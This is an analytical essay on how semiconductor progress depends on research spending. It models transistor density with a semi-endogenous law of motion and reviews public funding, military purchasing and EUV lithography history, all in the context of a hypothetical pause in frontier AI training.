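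Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result approximates the number of researchers the money could hire. The method treats spending on laboratory equipment as if it were spending on salaries. In the online appendix (2019), the team tried two other deflators, one that grew a percentage point faster and one based on national income per person. With these, research productivity fell by 5.8 or 5.6 percent a year, so the choice of deflator affects the result less than the choice of firms.

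The density calculation has no stated lag between research and results. A lag would hardly change the estimate, because growth is constant by assumption and research effort rose throughout. A separate calculation does use a five-year lag. It is based on total factor productivity, the industry's output relative to all its inputs, which is closer to production cost than density is. On that measure, research productivity fell by about 4.5 percent a year between 1975 and 2011 with the two alternative deflators.

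### A law of motion for chip progress

These trends fit a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives progress but each further improvement takes more research than the last. The model has one equation, called a law of motion because it gives the speed of progress at each moment:

growth of A = g₀ × (S/S₀) × A^(−b)

A is transistor density relative to the starting year, so it begins at 1. S is research effort, S₀ is effort at the start, and g₀ is the starting growth rate of 35 percent. The exponent b measures how fast improvements get harder to find. If b were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep density growing at 35 percent forever.

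For chip density (A) to keep growing at a constant rate, research effort has to grow as fast as A^b. If A grows at 35 percent a year, A^b grows at b × 35 percent. Effort grew at about 6.8 percent a year, so b is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore raises the research needed to maintain the growth rate by 15 percent (2^0.2 = 1.15). Effort has to rise about 7 percent a year, so the number of researchers has to double every ten years. Research budgets have to rise faster than that because pay also rises.

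An exponent of 0.2 is low compared with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy as a whole, where doubling productivity would multiply the research needed by about ten. Chip research lost productivity quickly because density grew so fast, not because each gain made the next one much harder. Bloom and colleagues think the industry's research effort probably grew because demand for better chips rose fast enough to justify the rising cost. This is a demand-pull explanation of research budgets, but they did not test it.

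Now suppose that research effort stops growing, so that S = S₀. The equation becomes

dA/dt = g₀ × A^(1−b)

which means that A^b rises by the same amount, b × g₀, every year. Since A starts at 1,

A = (1 + b × g₀ × t)^(1/b)

With b = 0.2 and g₀ = 0.35, b × g₀ is 0.07. After five years, density has risen by a factor of 1.35^5, or about 4.5, compared with 5.8 on the old trend.

| Years | Density on trend | Density with flat effort | Growth rate with flat effort | Time behind trend |
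|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 31% | 2 months |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 26% | 9 months |
| 10 | 33 | 14 | 21% | 2.4 years |
| 20 | 1,100 | 80 | 15% | 7.5 years |

Over the long run, Moore's law depended on growing research budgets. By this formula, if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips in 2014 would have been only about as dense as actual 1991 chips. But when effort stops growing, progress slows gradually, because existing researchers keep finding improvements. Five years of flat effort would set chips back only nine months. The premise that chips keep improving during a training halt would therefore still mostly hold through a few years of stagnant research, though cuts in effort would slow progress more.

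Keeping research effort constant requires a growing budget when researchers' pay rises. American graduates' average earnings roughly doubled between 1995 and 2015, an increase of a little over 3 percent a year. If pay kept rising at that rate, a budget fixed in dollars would fund about 3 percent fewer researchers each year.

Lost progress would also take a long time to recover. If research effort stayed flat for five years and then returned to its old path, density would at first grow about 37 percent a year instead of 35, because the easier problems would still be unsolved. Density would start 22 percent below the old trend and still be 12 percent below it ten years later.

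When research effort stops rising, growth slows more sharply if effort had been rising quickly beforehand. With flat effort, the growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 + b × g₀ × t), where b × g₀ is the yearly growth in effort that used to keep progress steady. If an AI boom has made chip research grow unusually fast merely to maintain the pace of progress, the same five years of flat effort would slow progress more.

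### What two trends can and cannot show

Economists allow for duplicated work by raising S/S₀ to a power, λ, that is usually below one. Bloom and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main estimates, partly because there is no consensus on the right value. With λ = 0.75, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8.

Duplication reduces the progress lost by keeping research effort flat, because the extra researchers would have added less. A more serious problem is that, once duplication is allowed for, the estimate can't determine b and λ separately. It uses only two trends, one in effort and one in density, and any combination in which b is about 0.2 × λ fits both equally well.

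| λ | b | Density after 5 years of flat effort | Density after 10 years of flat effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.8 | 33 |

The last row is the most extreme form of technology push. Density would have followed the same path whatever firms spent, and the increase in research since 1971 would have achieved nothing. The two trends can't rule this out, though it is hard to believe of an industry that paid for the research itself for more than forty years. They also can't show whether λ is nearer 1 or 0.5. Settling either question would require cases in which research budgets changed for reasons unrelated to technical progress.

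Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, make the related criticism that economists can always match the data by choosing a different b for each industry and period. They also dispute the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Among all American firms, patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that increased its research spending by 1 percent got 0.26 percent more patents at the start of that period and 0.48 percent more at the end.

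Their results cover the whole economy and provide little evidence about chips in particular. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent over the period, so most of the later breakthroughs came from outside manufacturing. Patents per research dollar can also rise while density gains per research dollar fall, if each patent adds less to density. The criticism is stronger for the economy as a whole, where regulation and competition, as well as ideas, affect growth. They affect transistor density less directly because it is a technical quantity.

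### The mix of firms and the choice of measure

The blog Nintil objected that the industry total combines firms with very different roles. Intel dominates the spending data, while companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices may have done little to raise the maximum number of transistors on a chip. Intel may have become worse at finding chip improvements, rather than the improvements becoming harder to find. Between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a common speed test and Intel's improved by half, even though AMD spent far less. However, AMD started from a much weaker position and may have benefited from what Intel had already learned.

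Nintil then repeated the calculation for only TSMC and the equipment makers, because they work on manufacturing chips rather than designing them. Their spending rose about fifteenfold between 1995 and 2015, and their research effort about eightfold. Nintil concluded that the original result stands. The new figure implies a faster decline than the baseline, because an eightfold rise in 20 years is more than 10 percent a year. Taken at face value, it gives a b of about 0.3, and five years of flat effort would raise density 4.1 times instead of 4.5. But TSMC was still catching up with the leading manufacturers in 1995, so some of this growth probably has the same cause as Intel's after 1971.

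Density is also a poor measure of how useful a chip is. Since the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors stopped bringing automatic gains in speed and power use, extra transistors have helped only if designers found a use for them. AI accelerators have improved faster than density alone would suggest. Moore's law would give a factor of eight over the six years between Nvidia's P100 and H100, but computation per dollar rose 17-fold, partly because of number formats with fewer digits.

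The law of motion can describe price-performance instead of density, but b then has to change. If price-performance grows by 40 percent a year and effort by 7 percent, b is 0.175. The relevant research is also broader, covering number formats, memory and software as well as transistors. A value of b estimated from density is therefore only a rough guide to how much computation a dollar will buy.

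### Moore's law as a target

The steadiness of Moore's law may be partly deliberate. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, Moore designed it as a tool to encourage innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time, so Moore and his closest colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry. They also helped establish the national and international technology roadmaps, which set out what chips should be able to do by a given year and what chipmakers would need from their suppliers to make them.

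A roadmap helps suppliers coordinate their timing, which more research money alone would not do. Suppose a new process needs a lithography machine, a light-sensitive coating and an inspection tool, each from a different supplier. If two are ready in 2028 and the third in 2030, the factory cannot start until 2030, and the first two suppliers wait two years for their sales. A supplier worried about such a wait will delay its own work. If all three trust a common date, each can invest without guessing when the others will be ready.

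If firms set the 35 percent rate as a target and then spent whatever it took on research to reach it, the figure of 18 would still measure how much more that rate cost in 2014 than in 1971. But it would not show how fast density would have grown if the industry had spent twice as much, or half.

Coordination could also change the effect of a slump. When suppliers are tightly linked, one firm postponing a machine could delay a whole process node, whereas in the law of motion each lost researcher removes a small amount of progress and the slowdown is gradual. On the other hand, a shared schedule might keep research going through a bad year, because a firm that falls behind its rivals may lose its customers. The international roadmap ended in 2016 and far fewer firms now make leading-edge chips, so coordination depends more on direct dealings between companies such as TSMC and ASML, and on whether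 they expect each other to keep investing.

### Recent research spending and the part played by AI

World spending on chip research, excluding equipment makers, rose from $53.8 billion in 2012 to $98.8 billion in 2023, according to figures from the analysis firm TechInsights in DIGITIMES's *TechInsights* (2024). That is an increase of 5.7 percent a year, but some of it went to higher pay. Research effort probably grew by only 2 or 3 percent a year, well below the 7 percent needed for steady progress. If density was still growing 35 percent a year in 2012, the law of motion implies that its growth slowed to about 24 percent a year by 2023.

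Growth in the number of transistors per unit area has slowed much more than that. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which entered production in 2025, packs about 15 percent more transistors into the same area than the version of its 3-nanometre process from two years earlier, or 7 percent more a year. The exponent may therefore be rising as silicon transistors approach their physical limits, in which case 0.2 is too optimistic for the coming decade. Transistor counts have grown faster than density because designers have found other ways to add transistors. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion, compared with 80 billion in the H100, but it uses two large pieces of silicon instead of one.

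Research spending has accelerated since 2023. TechSpot reported that the 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on research in 2024, 17 percent more than the year before. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, increased its research budget by 47 percent to $12.5 billion, while TSMC, which develops the processes for making them, increased its budget by 8.8 percent to $6.36 billion.

Chinese firms are also spending more. TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios* (2026) puts research spending by listed Chinese chip companies at a record 107 billion yuan in 2025, or about $15 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the chip designer Moore Threads spent about half its revenue on research. Much of this spending is meant to make China self-sufficient, so it probably repeats work that foreign firms have done. If so, world totals will overstate the growth in research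 that advances the leading edge.

AI may also make chip research more productive. Google said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its language models, had simplified an arithmetic circuit that the company would use in a future TPU. In the law of motion, such help has the same effect as adding researchers. If AI tools made every chip researcher 20 percent more productive, growth would rise from 35 to 42 percent a year, then gradually fall back towards its old rate as the easier gains ran out. To keep growth at 35 percent with a constant number of researchers, the tools would have to raise productivity by a further 7 percent every year.

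Nintil asks why problems should get harder faster than researchers' tools improve, but has no explanation. Chip engineers' design software kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity still fell by 6.8 percent a year. AI would have to add 7 percent a year on top of such improvements in software. During a training halt, engineers could keep using existing AI models and find new uses for them, but would not get more capable ones.

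## Public research and military purchasing in chip history

Chip firms fund most of their own research, so a fall in sales could slow progress unless someone else, most likely government, replaced the lost funding. American governments have supported chips both by paying for research, a form of technology push, and by buying chips for weapons and spacecraft, which is demand pull.

### How Bell Labs found the transistor

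A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can amplify signals or act as a switch. Scientists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented it in late 1947. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) reconstructs how they did it.

Bell had a commercial motive for its solid-state research. Mowery explains in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) that Bell's research director expected long-distance calls to require huge numbers of relays and repeaters, and hoped solid-state physics would provide a substitute. This demand already existed in the 1930s, but the solid-state amplifier that Bell physicist William Shockley built in 1939 didn't work.

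The main change between 1939 and 1947 was in knowledge of semiconductors. During the war, scientists at Bell and Purdue University worked on better radar components, and much of this research was under a government programme. They learned to make very pure crystals of germanium and silicon and to add precise amounts of impurities, which determine how the crystals conduct. A quantum theory of semiconductors had existed since 1931, and physicists now had materials that behaved as it described.

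After the war Bell set up a solid-state group with about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Shockley first tried to control the current in a semiconductor with an external electric field, but the effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that the crystal's surface was trapping the electrons. In one of the experiments that followed, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a piece of germanium and found that current through one increased the current through the other. The device was an amplifier, though not the kind they were trying to make. The explanation of this result led Shockley to design a better type, the junction transistor, before anyone had built one.

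Nobody at Bell could have used the rule p × m × N > F to choose this project, because nobody had yet thought of the successful design. Managers funded the group because they thought better knowledge of semiconductors would probably produce something useful in telephones. Demand therefore helps explain why Bell paid for the research, but not what the researchers found or when. A Signal Corps scientist later recalled that the Army-funded Purdue group had been only about six months behind Bell. If that is right, the transistor would have arrived at nearly the same time without Bell, as technology-push theorists would expect.

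Early transistors could behave differently after someone slammed a door, and Bell spent more on making them reliable and economical than on the original research. By 1953 the Defense Department was also funding pilot production lines at five companies. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that in 1956 the Army committed another $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve firms, which paid for their own equipment and factory space.

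### The FinFET's wait for a factory

Public research contributed more directly to the FinFET, the fin-shaped transistor that replaced the flat kind in leading-edge processors. In a flat transistor, an electrode called the gate lies on top of the channel, the path for current, and switches the current on and off. As engineers shortened the channel, more current leaked through silicon too far below the gate for it to control. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate draped over it, so none of the silicon is far from the gate.

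The fin also carries more current for the space it takes up. Current flows mainly along the surfaces that the gate covers, so the effective width of the channel is roughly

2 × fin height + fin width

According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Intel's first fins were 34 nanometres high and 8 wide. That gives an effective width of 76 nanometres from a fin 8 nanometres across, although fins also need gaps between them. In the 10-nanometre process that Intel announced in 2017, the fins were 46 nanometres high and 7 wide, with an effective width of 99 nanometres.

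A Japanese team led by Hisamoto made an early version of the FinFET, called DELTA. Chenming Hu, Jeff Bokor and Tsu-Jae King Liu began work on the FinFET at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1997 (Rhodes, 2011, *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*). DARPA, the American military's long-range research agency, supported them through a project called the 25-nm Switch. Its managers wanted a transistor that would still work at sizes where they expected flat ones to fail.

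Intel announced its version of the transistor in May 2011, 14 years after the Berkeley project began, and planned to mass-produce processors with it by the end of that year. IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* reported that the new shape would let Intel shrink its smallest features from 32 to 22 nanometres and halve power consumption, which the flat design could not have done.

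Hu told the engineering association IEEE (2020) that the industry waited because the old transistor still worked, and "you never fix anything that's not broken". Chipmakers adopted fins at about the size DARPA had predicted. Research made the device available, and firms started using it once the existing technology failed. This fits Dosi's theory of trajectories better than a simple push or pull theory, since a larger market would have given Intel little reason to switch while flat transistors were still improving.

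It is hard to say how much DARPA's money changed the outcome. The Japanese work suggests that someone would eventually have developed a fin-shaped transistor without it, but Intel might not have had a well-tested design when it needed one. The long wait shows that public research done before a slump can still be useful during it. If training stopped for five years, chipmakers could draw on devices that university researchers had already demonstrated, provided they could afford to develop them for production.

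### Minuteman, Apollo and the first integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild designed a version that was practical to manufacture. Private buyers were doubtful. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chipmaker, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers.

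In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits. The Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both agencies needed light, reliable electronics and were willing to pay for an unproven technology. The table uses Slomovic's figures for American shipments and counts everything the government did not buy as private purchases. Some figures for the first three years are estimates.

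| Year | Bought by government ($ million) | Bought privately ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Mowery reproduces another set of figures, in which the government's share in 1965 is 55 percent instead of 72. In both sets, the government began as the only buyer and its share then fell quickly, even though its spending rose each year.

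Apollo's computer used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. The total of $4 million to $6 million was about 5 percent of what the government spent on integrated circuits up to 1965. Apollo therefore probably mattered more for being an early and demanding customer than for the size of its orders. Texas Instruments designed 22 custom circuits for the Minuteman II missile, which had overtaken Apollo as the largest user by 1965.

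Prices fell quickly. By 1964 manufacturers were quoting about $3 for a simple logic circuit if the customer ordered close to 100,000. Part of the reason was practice. Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, which Mowery cites, found that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. If d is the fall per doubling, the cost after n doublings is

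starting cost × (1 − d)^n

This formula gives a rough estimate of how much the government's orders lowered costs, if dollar sales can stand in for output. By the end of 1964, the industry had sold $61 million of integrated circuits, including $7 million to private buyers. With private sales alone, cumulative output would have been about three doublings smaller, and costs would have been two to three times as high. By the end of 1968, private buyers accounted for $426 million of the $828 million in cumulative sales, and costs would have been 24 to 41 percent higher without the government's orders.

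Private sales reached a total of $61 million around mid-1966, so on this calculation government orders brought the early cost reductions forward by about a year and a half. The true figure could be higher, because private buyers were partly responding to the lower prices that government orders had made possible. It could also be lower, because the formula attributes the whole fall in costs to output, although part of it came from research that firms might have done anyway.

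The government's 1962 orders for integrated circuits come closer than most evidence to the shift in demand that Mowery and Rosenberg asked for, because the circuits were still expensive and the government had its own reasons for wanting them. But Kilby and Noyce had already made the basic inventions. The orders can explain how quickly the circuits became cheap, but they came too late to have prompted the inventions. At most, the expectation of such orders could have done so.

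### Were purchases more important than research contracts?

Most historians think the American government helped the chip industry more by buying chips than by funding research. In a 1977 MIT study, which Slomovic quotes, Utterback and Murray concluded that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors had come directly from defence-sponsored projects. Defence-funded research also produced fewer patents than commercial research, and firms used a smaller proportion of those patents commercially.

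The armed forces backed the wrong designs in the 1950s. The Army spent $26 million on packing separate components into small modules. The Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force tried to build solid devices that did the work of a whole circuit without containing recognisable parts. Kilby's circuit fitted none of these programmes, and Texas Instruments paid for his work itself. But the company knew that the military wanted smaller electronics, and Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million development contract after Kilby showed that his idea worked.

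Research contracts and purchases also went to different firms. *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises* (Ran, 2007) gives figures for 1959, taken from earlier histories. AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight established makers of vacuum tubes received 78 percent of government research funding for semiconductors but made only 37 percent of sales. Newer firms made the other 63 percent, and 69 percent of sales to the military. An agency that funds research has to guess who will succeed, so it may prefer companies it already knows, whereas a buyer can judge the finished product.

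In a 1982 study of the industry, which Slomovic summarises, Richard Levin gives several reasons why military purchases had such a large effect. High prices for the first units justified firms' initial investment, and large orders gave them practice in manufacturing. The military also paid firms while work was in progress, reported faults in detail and set very demanding specifications. It usually required a second company to be able to make each part, so suppliers had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge with each other.

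Several benefits of military purchasing do not come automatically with a large market. Advance payments reduce a firm's risk much as a research grant does, and the rule requiring a second supplier spread knowledge that an ordinary customer would have let the inventor keep. The purchases are therefore evidence for a special kind of demand pull, and ordinary sales of the same value may encourage less innovation.

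Statistical work on the wider economy supports this. Draca (2013) compared the effects of military orders and civilian sales at publicly traded American companies. According to ITIF's *Guns and Butter* (2014), the study found that an increase in military orders raised patenting and research spending about twice as much as an equal increase in civilian sales. In the early 1980s, military orders accounted for 4 percent of companies' sales but 11.4 percent of patents and 6.5 percent of research spending. The study was not specific to chips, so the ratio may be different for them.

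The case against research contracts is weaker than it looks. Counting major inventions leaves out the pilot lines and production engineering that the military paid for in the 1950s to make existing inventions usable, as well as the knowledge that firms took from the wartime work on crystals. The federal government paid for nearly a quarter of the industry's research in the late 1950s, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without that money. Ran looked for data on whether defence suppliers later did better than similar firms and found almost none.

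### Public programmes in a commercial industry

Government had less influence once other customers outspent it. The microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, grew out of work for makers of electronic calculators. By the late 1970s military chips often lagged behind commercial ones, so the Defense Department started the VHSIC programme to develop very fast circuits for weapons. The department planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years, but the programme took ten years and cost nearly $900 million.

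Before the programme ended, Slomovic reported that it had met the technical goals of its first phase. Mowery later judged that it had failed to meet its objectives. Intel refused to take part, and by 1988 it was preparing a commercial processor with more than a million transistors. Firms outside the programme were thus developing similar technology for commercial sale. Several of them had worried that the military would restrict what they could sell.

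The government then tried funding research that competitors would share. In 1987, when Japanese firms were taking market share, 14 American companies with more than 80 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity founded SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing. The federal government paid half of its budget of about $200 million a year.

SEMATECH's founders had hoped to share manufacturing methods, but they were unwilling to reveal their best ones to each other. SEMATECH turned instead to helping equipment makers develop better machines, and to the roadmaps that coordinated the industry's plans. Members could agree on this more easily because they all bought machines from the same suppliers. Even so, they did not always buy the equipment they had helped to develop.

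*High Tech R&D Subsidies*, a working paper on SEMATECH, gives two hypotheses about how a subsidy of this kind affects firms' own research spending. The "commitment" hypothesis is that membership obliges firms to spend more on research that also benefits their rivals. The "sharing" hypothesis is that members spend less because they stop duplicating each other's work.

In the published version, Irwin and Klenow (1996) found that SEMATECH members reduced their research spending compared with non-members, which supports the sharing hypothesis. They controlled for lasting differences between firms, each firm's age and industry-wide changes in each year. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 National Research Council review, describes their estimate as small and only marginally significant.

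Lower spending does not necessarily mean slower progress. If five firms were each spending $20 million to solve the same problem with an etching machine, they could fund one $40 million joint project instead, cutting their total spending by 60 percent and still getting the solution. They might get it later, though, if the five separate teams would have tried different approaches. Spending data cannot show which happened at SEMATECH.

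American chipmakers and equipment firms regained market share in the early 1990s. Mowery attributes much of this recovery to the decline of their Japanese competitors and to new chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan, which bought American equipment. Federal funding for the SEMATECH consortium had ended by 1997, but companies kept paying for it, so they presumably found it useful.

### What public money could replace in a slump

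Public research could probably keep new device ideas coming even if chip sales collapsed, because the early stages are cheap. Bell's group had a few dozen scientists, and the FinFET began as a university project. National laboratories also did early work on EUV lithography. If the funding continued, knowledge of possible future chips would keep growing through a training halt. But most of the benefit would come much later, judging by the FinFET, which took 14 years to reach production.

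Replacing firms' own research would be far more expensive. American chip companies spent $76.8 billion on research in 2025. If a slump cut that by a fifth, research spending would fall by about $15 billion a year. The federal contribution to SEMATECH was $100 million a year, and even three times that amount, a generous allowance for inflation, would replace only 2 percent of the lost spending. To fund a quarter of the industry's research, as it did in the late 1950s, the federal government would need to spend about $26 billion a year on top of the companies' present budgets.

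In the law of motion for chip density, cutting research effort by a fifth initially lowers density growth from 35 to 28 percent a year. An extra $2 billion of public research would raise growth to only about 29 percent, even if each public dollar achieved as much as a private one. Scientists exploring new transistors also cannot replace engineers trying to get a particular factory process to work.

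Governments could buy chips, as they did in the 1960s. That worked because the market was tiny. From 1962 to 1964, the American government bought almost 90% of all integrated circuits for $54 million. Buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, replacing half of the demand for a year would cost about $120 billion.

Other private customers are a more realistic replacement. The American government accounted for 27 percent of semiconductor sales in 1967. By 1971 its purchases of semiconductors of all kinds had fallen by 36 percent, from $303 million to $193 million, but commercial demand grew enough to raise the industry's total shipments by 37 percent. Makers of leading-edge logic would be in a similar position if AI orders fell, but makers of high-bandwidth memory would not.

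Public research also depends on political priorities. The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme took almost all of the Defense Department's money for silicon research in the 1980s, according to the Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), a committee that advised the department. When the programme ended, nearly all of that support ended too. A government that had stopped frontier AI training because it feared more capable AI might also be reluctant to pay for better AI chips.

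## Extreme ultraviolet lithography, who paid and how long it took

EUV lithography is a useful test of demand pull and technology push because different groups paid for it at different times over about 35 years. Telephone companies and government laboratories did the early research. Chipmakers took over the funding when public money ran out, and a machine maker and its customers paid for the last stage. Work continued through two deep slumps in chip sales, in 2001 and 2009.

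### Why shorter wavelengths print smaller features

Engineers call the patterned plate in a lithography machine a mask. Light spreads out after it meets the mask's fine details, which blurs the image on the silicon wafer, but shorter wavelengths spread less. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is

k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lenses or mirrors collect. The factor k₁ depends on the mask, the lighting and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and it can't go below 0.25. "Feature" here means half the distance from one line to the next.

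The practical resolutions in the table come from ASML's *Annual Report 2012*, except for the last row, which comes from *EUV Lithography Science*, a page by CXRO, a research centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Practical resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet with water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV, 2010 | 13.5 nm | 0.25 | 14 nm | 27 nm |
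| EUV, 2013 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 22 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 7.5 nm |

By 2007 ASML had raised the numerical aperture of its 193 nm machines to 1.35, close to the practical limit, by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers could still split a dense pattern between several masks and print them one after another. They were making 22-nanometre features this way by 2010, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*. But every extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with 193 nm light and nine with EUV, as VerWey (2024) reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

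### Mirrors, tin plasma, masks and resists

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror is a stack of very thin layers whose weak reflections reinforce each other, but it still loses a good deal of the light. If every mirror reflects 70 percent, ten in a row pass on less than 3 percent.

The light source therefore has to be extremely bright. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each 30 micrometres across, and turns them into plasma that emits EUV light. The laser is the most powerful in serial production, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019). The source also has to run for long periods without spraying the mirrors with tin.

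Masks also have to be mirrors, and they must be almost free of defects because the machine copies any defect onto chip after chip. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same amount of energy reaches the resist, the light-sensitive coating, in about a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, chance variation in where they land makes line edges rougher. Engineers can use more light to smooth the edges, but then the machine processes fewer wafers per hour.

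A factory needs all four parts at once, so spending more on mirrors would not have made production start sooner while the light source was too weak.

### From a doubted idea to EUV LLC

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began considering extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1984. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the optics society SPIE, he had read about new mirrors for these wavelengths, tested them and managed to focus an image. When he presented the result in 1986, the audience was highly sceptical. Hofman (2022) writes in *Making EUV*, ASML's own history, that the mirrors built on Russian research from the 1970s.

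Bell Labs put a similar proposal to the American government in 1986. VerWey recounts that the reviewers were extremely negative and wrote that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. Chipmakers reached that size within two decades. Technology-push theorists can point out that the idea arose from new mirrors when experts saw no use for it. But NTT and Bell Labs were both looking for a way to make future chips, so they were anticipating demand.

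Scientists in the laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory, proposed a complete EUV lithography system in 1988. In 1991 DARPA started a lithography programme that spent an estimated $1 billion over 14 years, though not all of it on EUV. Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992. The Department of Energy funded a national EUV programme from 1994 but stopped a few years later because of general budget cuts.

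Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it led other chipmakers in forming the company EUV LLC. They committed $250 million to EUV work by more than 100 researchers at three national laboratories, in exchange for rights to the inventions. This is good evidence for demand pull, since a chipmaker that expected to sell denser chips replaced public money with its own. But demand did not determine which technology succeeded. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. The X-ray method failed because nobody could solve its mask problems, and the electron method because it was too slow.

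The American government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese lithography firms, then the market leaders. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory and buy 55 percent of its components from American suppliers. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that shutting out the Japanese firms had prevented strong competition in EUV.

### Fifteen years of missed dates

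EUV LLC built a working prototype but missed its goal of having a factory-ready machine in 2004. In the mid-2000s ASML, Nikon and Canon promised production machines by 2009, and in 2012 the industry expected volume production in 2014. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019.

Most of the delay was technical. VerWey quotes a list of unsolved problems from the mid-2000s that includes weak and short-lived light sources, defective masks, the lifetime of the optics and inadequate resists. One conference speaker predicted in 2005 that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". Silicon Semiconductor reported that in January 2012 the light source was still limiting output and ASML hoped to reach 60 wafers per hour later that year. At the end of 2012, ASML could show a stable source power of only 40 watts.

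Engineers also kept finding ways to print smaller features with 193 nm light, which made EUV less urgent, much as flat transistors had delayed the FinFET. The delay in EUV therefore held back chip density less than it would have without an alternative.

Falling sales had little effect on the EUV programme. Worldwide chip sales fell 32 percent after the dot-com crash of 2001, and many firms had less to spend on research. But Intel's personal computer business stayed very profitable, so the company kept funding EUV. It also bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to secure Nikon's commitment to EUV, and invested $20 million in Cymer, a Californian developer of light sources. In 2009 ASML's sales fell by 46 percent, but it cut research spending by only 10 percent, to €467 million, which was slightly more than its gross profit for the year.

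Rising costs did more to reduce the number of competitors. In 2001, ASML and Nikon quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine, but ASML's first pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

### Why chipmakers paid ASML in 2012

In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to buy its shares and contribute to its research. Intel joined at once, and TSMC and Samsung followed in August. ASML announced the amounts for TSMC (ASML, 2012) and Samsung (ASML, 2012) separately. Intel's payment for shares can be calculated by subtracting Samsung's from the €3,016 million that ASML received from the two companies together (ASML, 2012).

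| Customer | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Committed to research, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2,513 million | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3,854 million | €1,381 million |

ASML returned all of the share money to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for research. According to ASML's *Form 6-K* (2012), a filing with the American securities regulator, about €0.9 billion of the research money was for EUV and €0.5 billion was for machines to handle larger, 450-millimetre wafers. The total the customers paid is therefore almost six times their contribution to EUV research.

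ASML's accounts don't support VerWey's claim that the company was short of cash. It held €2.7 billion in cash at the end of 2011, after making a profit of almost €1.5 billion that year and spending €700 million to buy back its own shares. ASML told investors that the customers' funding was "not essential as a cash resource" and that its purpose was to share risk and reward. Since ASML was returning money to investors, it could probably have raised more from them.

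Customers, unlike other investors, could commit to using the machines. Intel paid for research and also signed advance purchase orders, which reduced the risk that ASML would finish a machine and find that chipmakers had settled on another method. The programme also helped ASML and its customers agree on a timetable.

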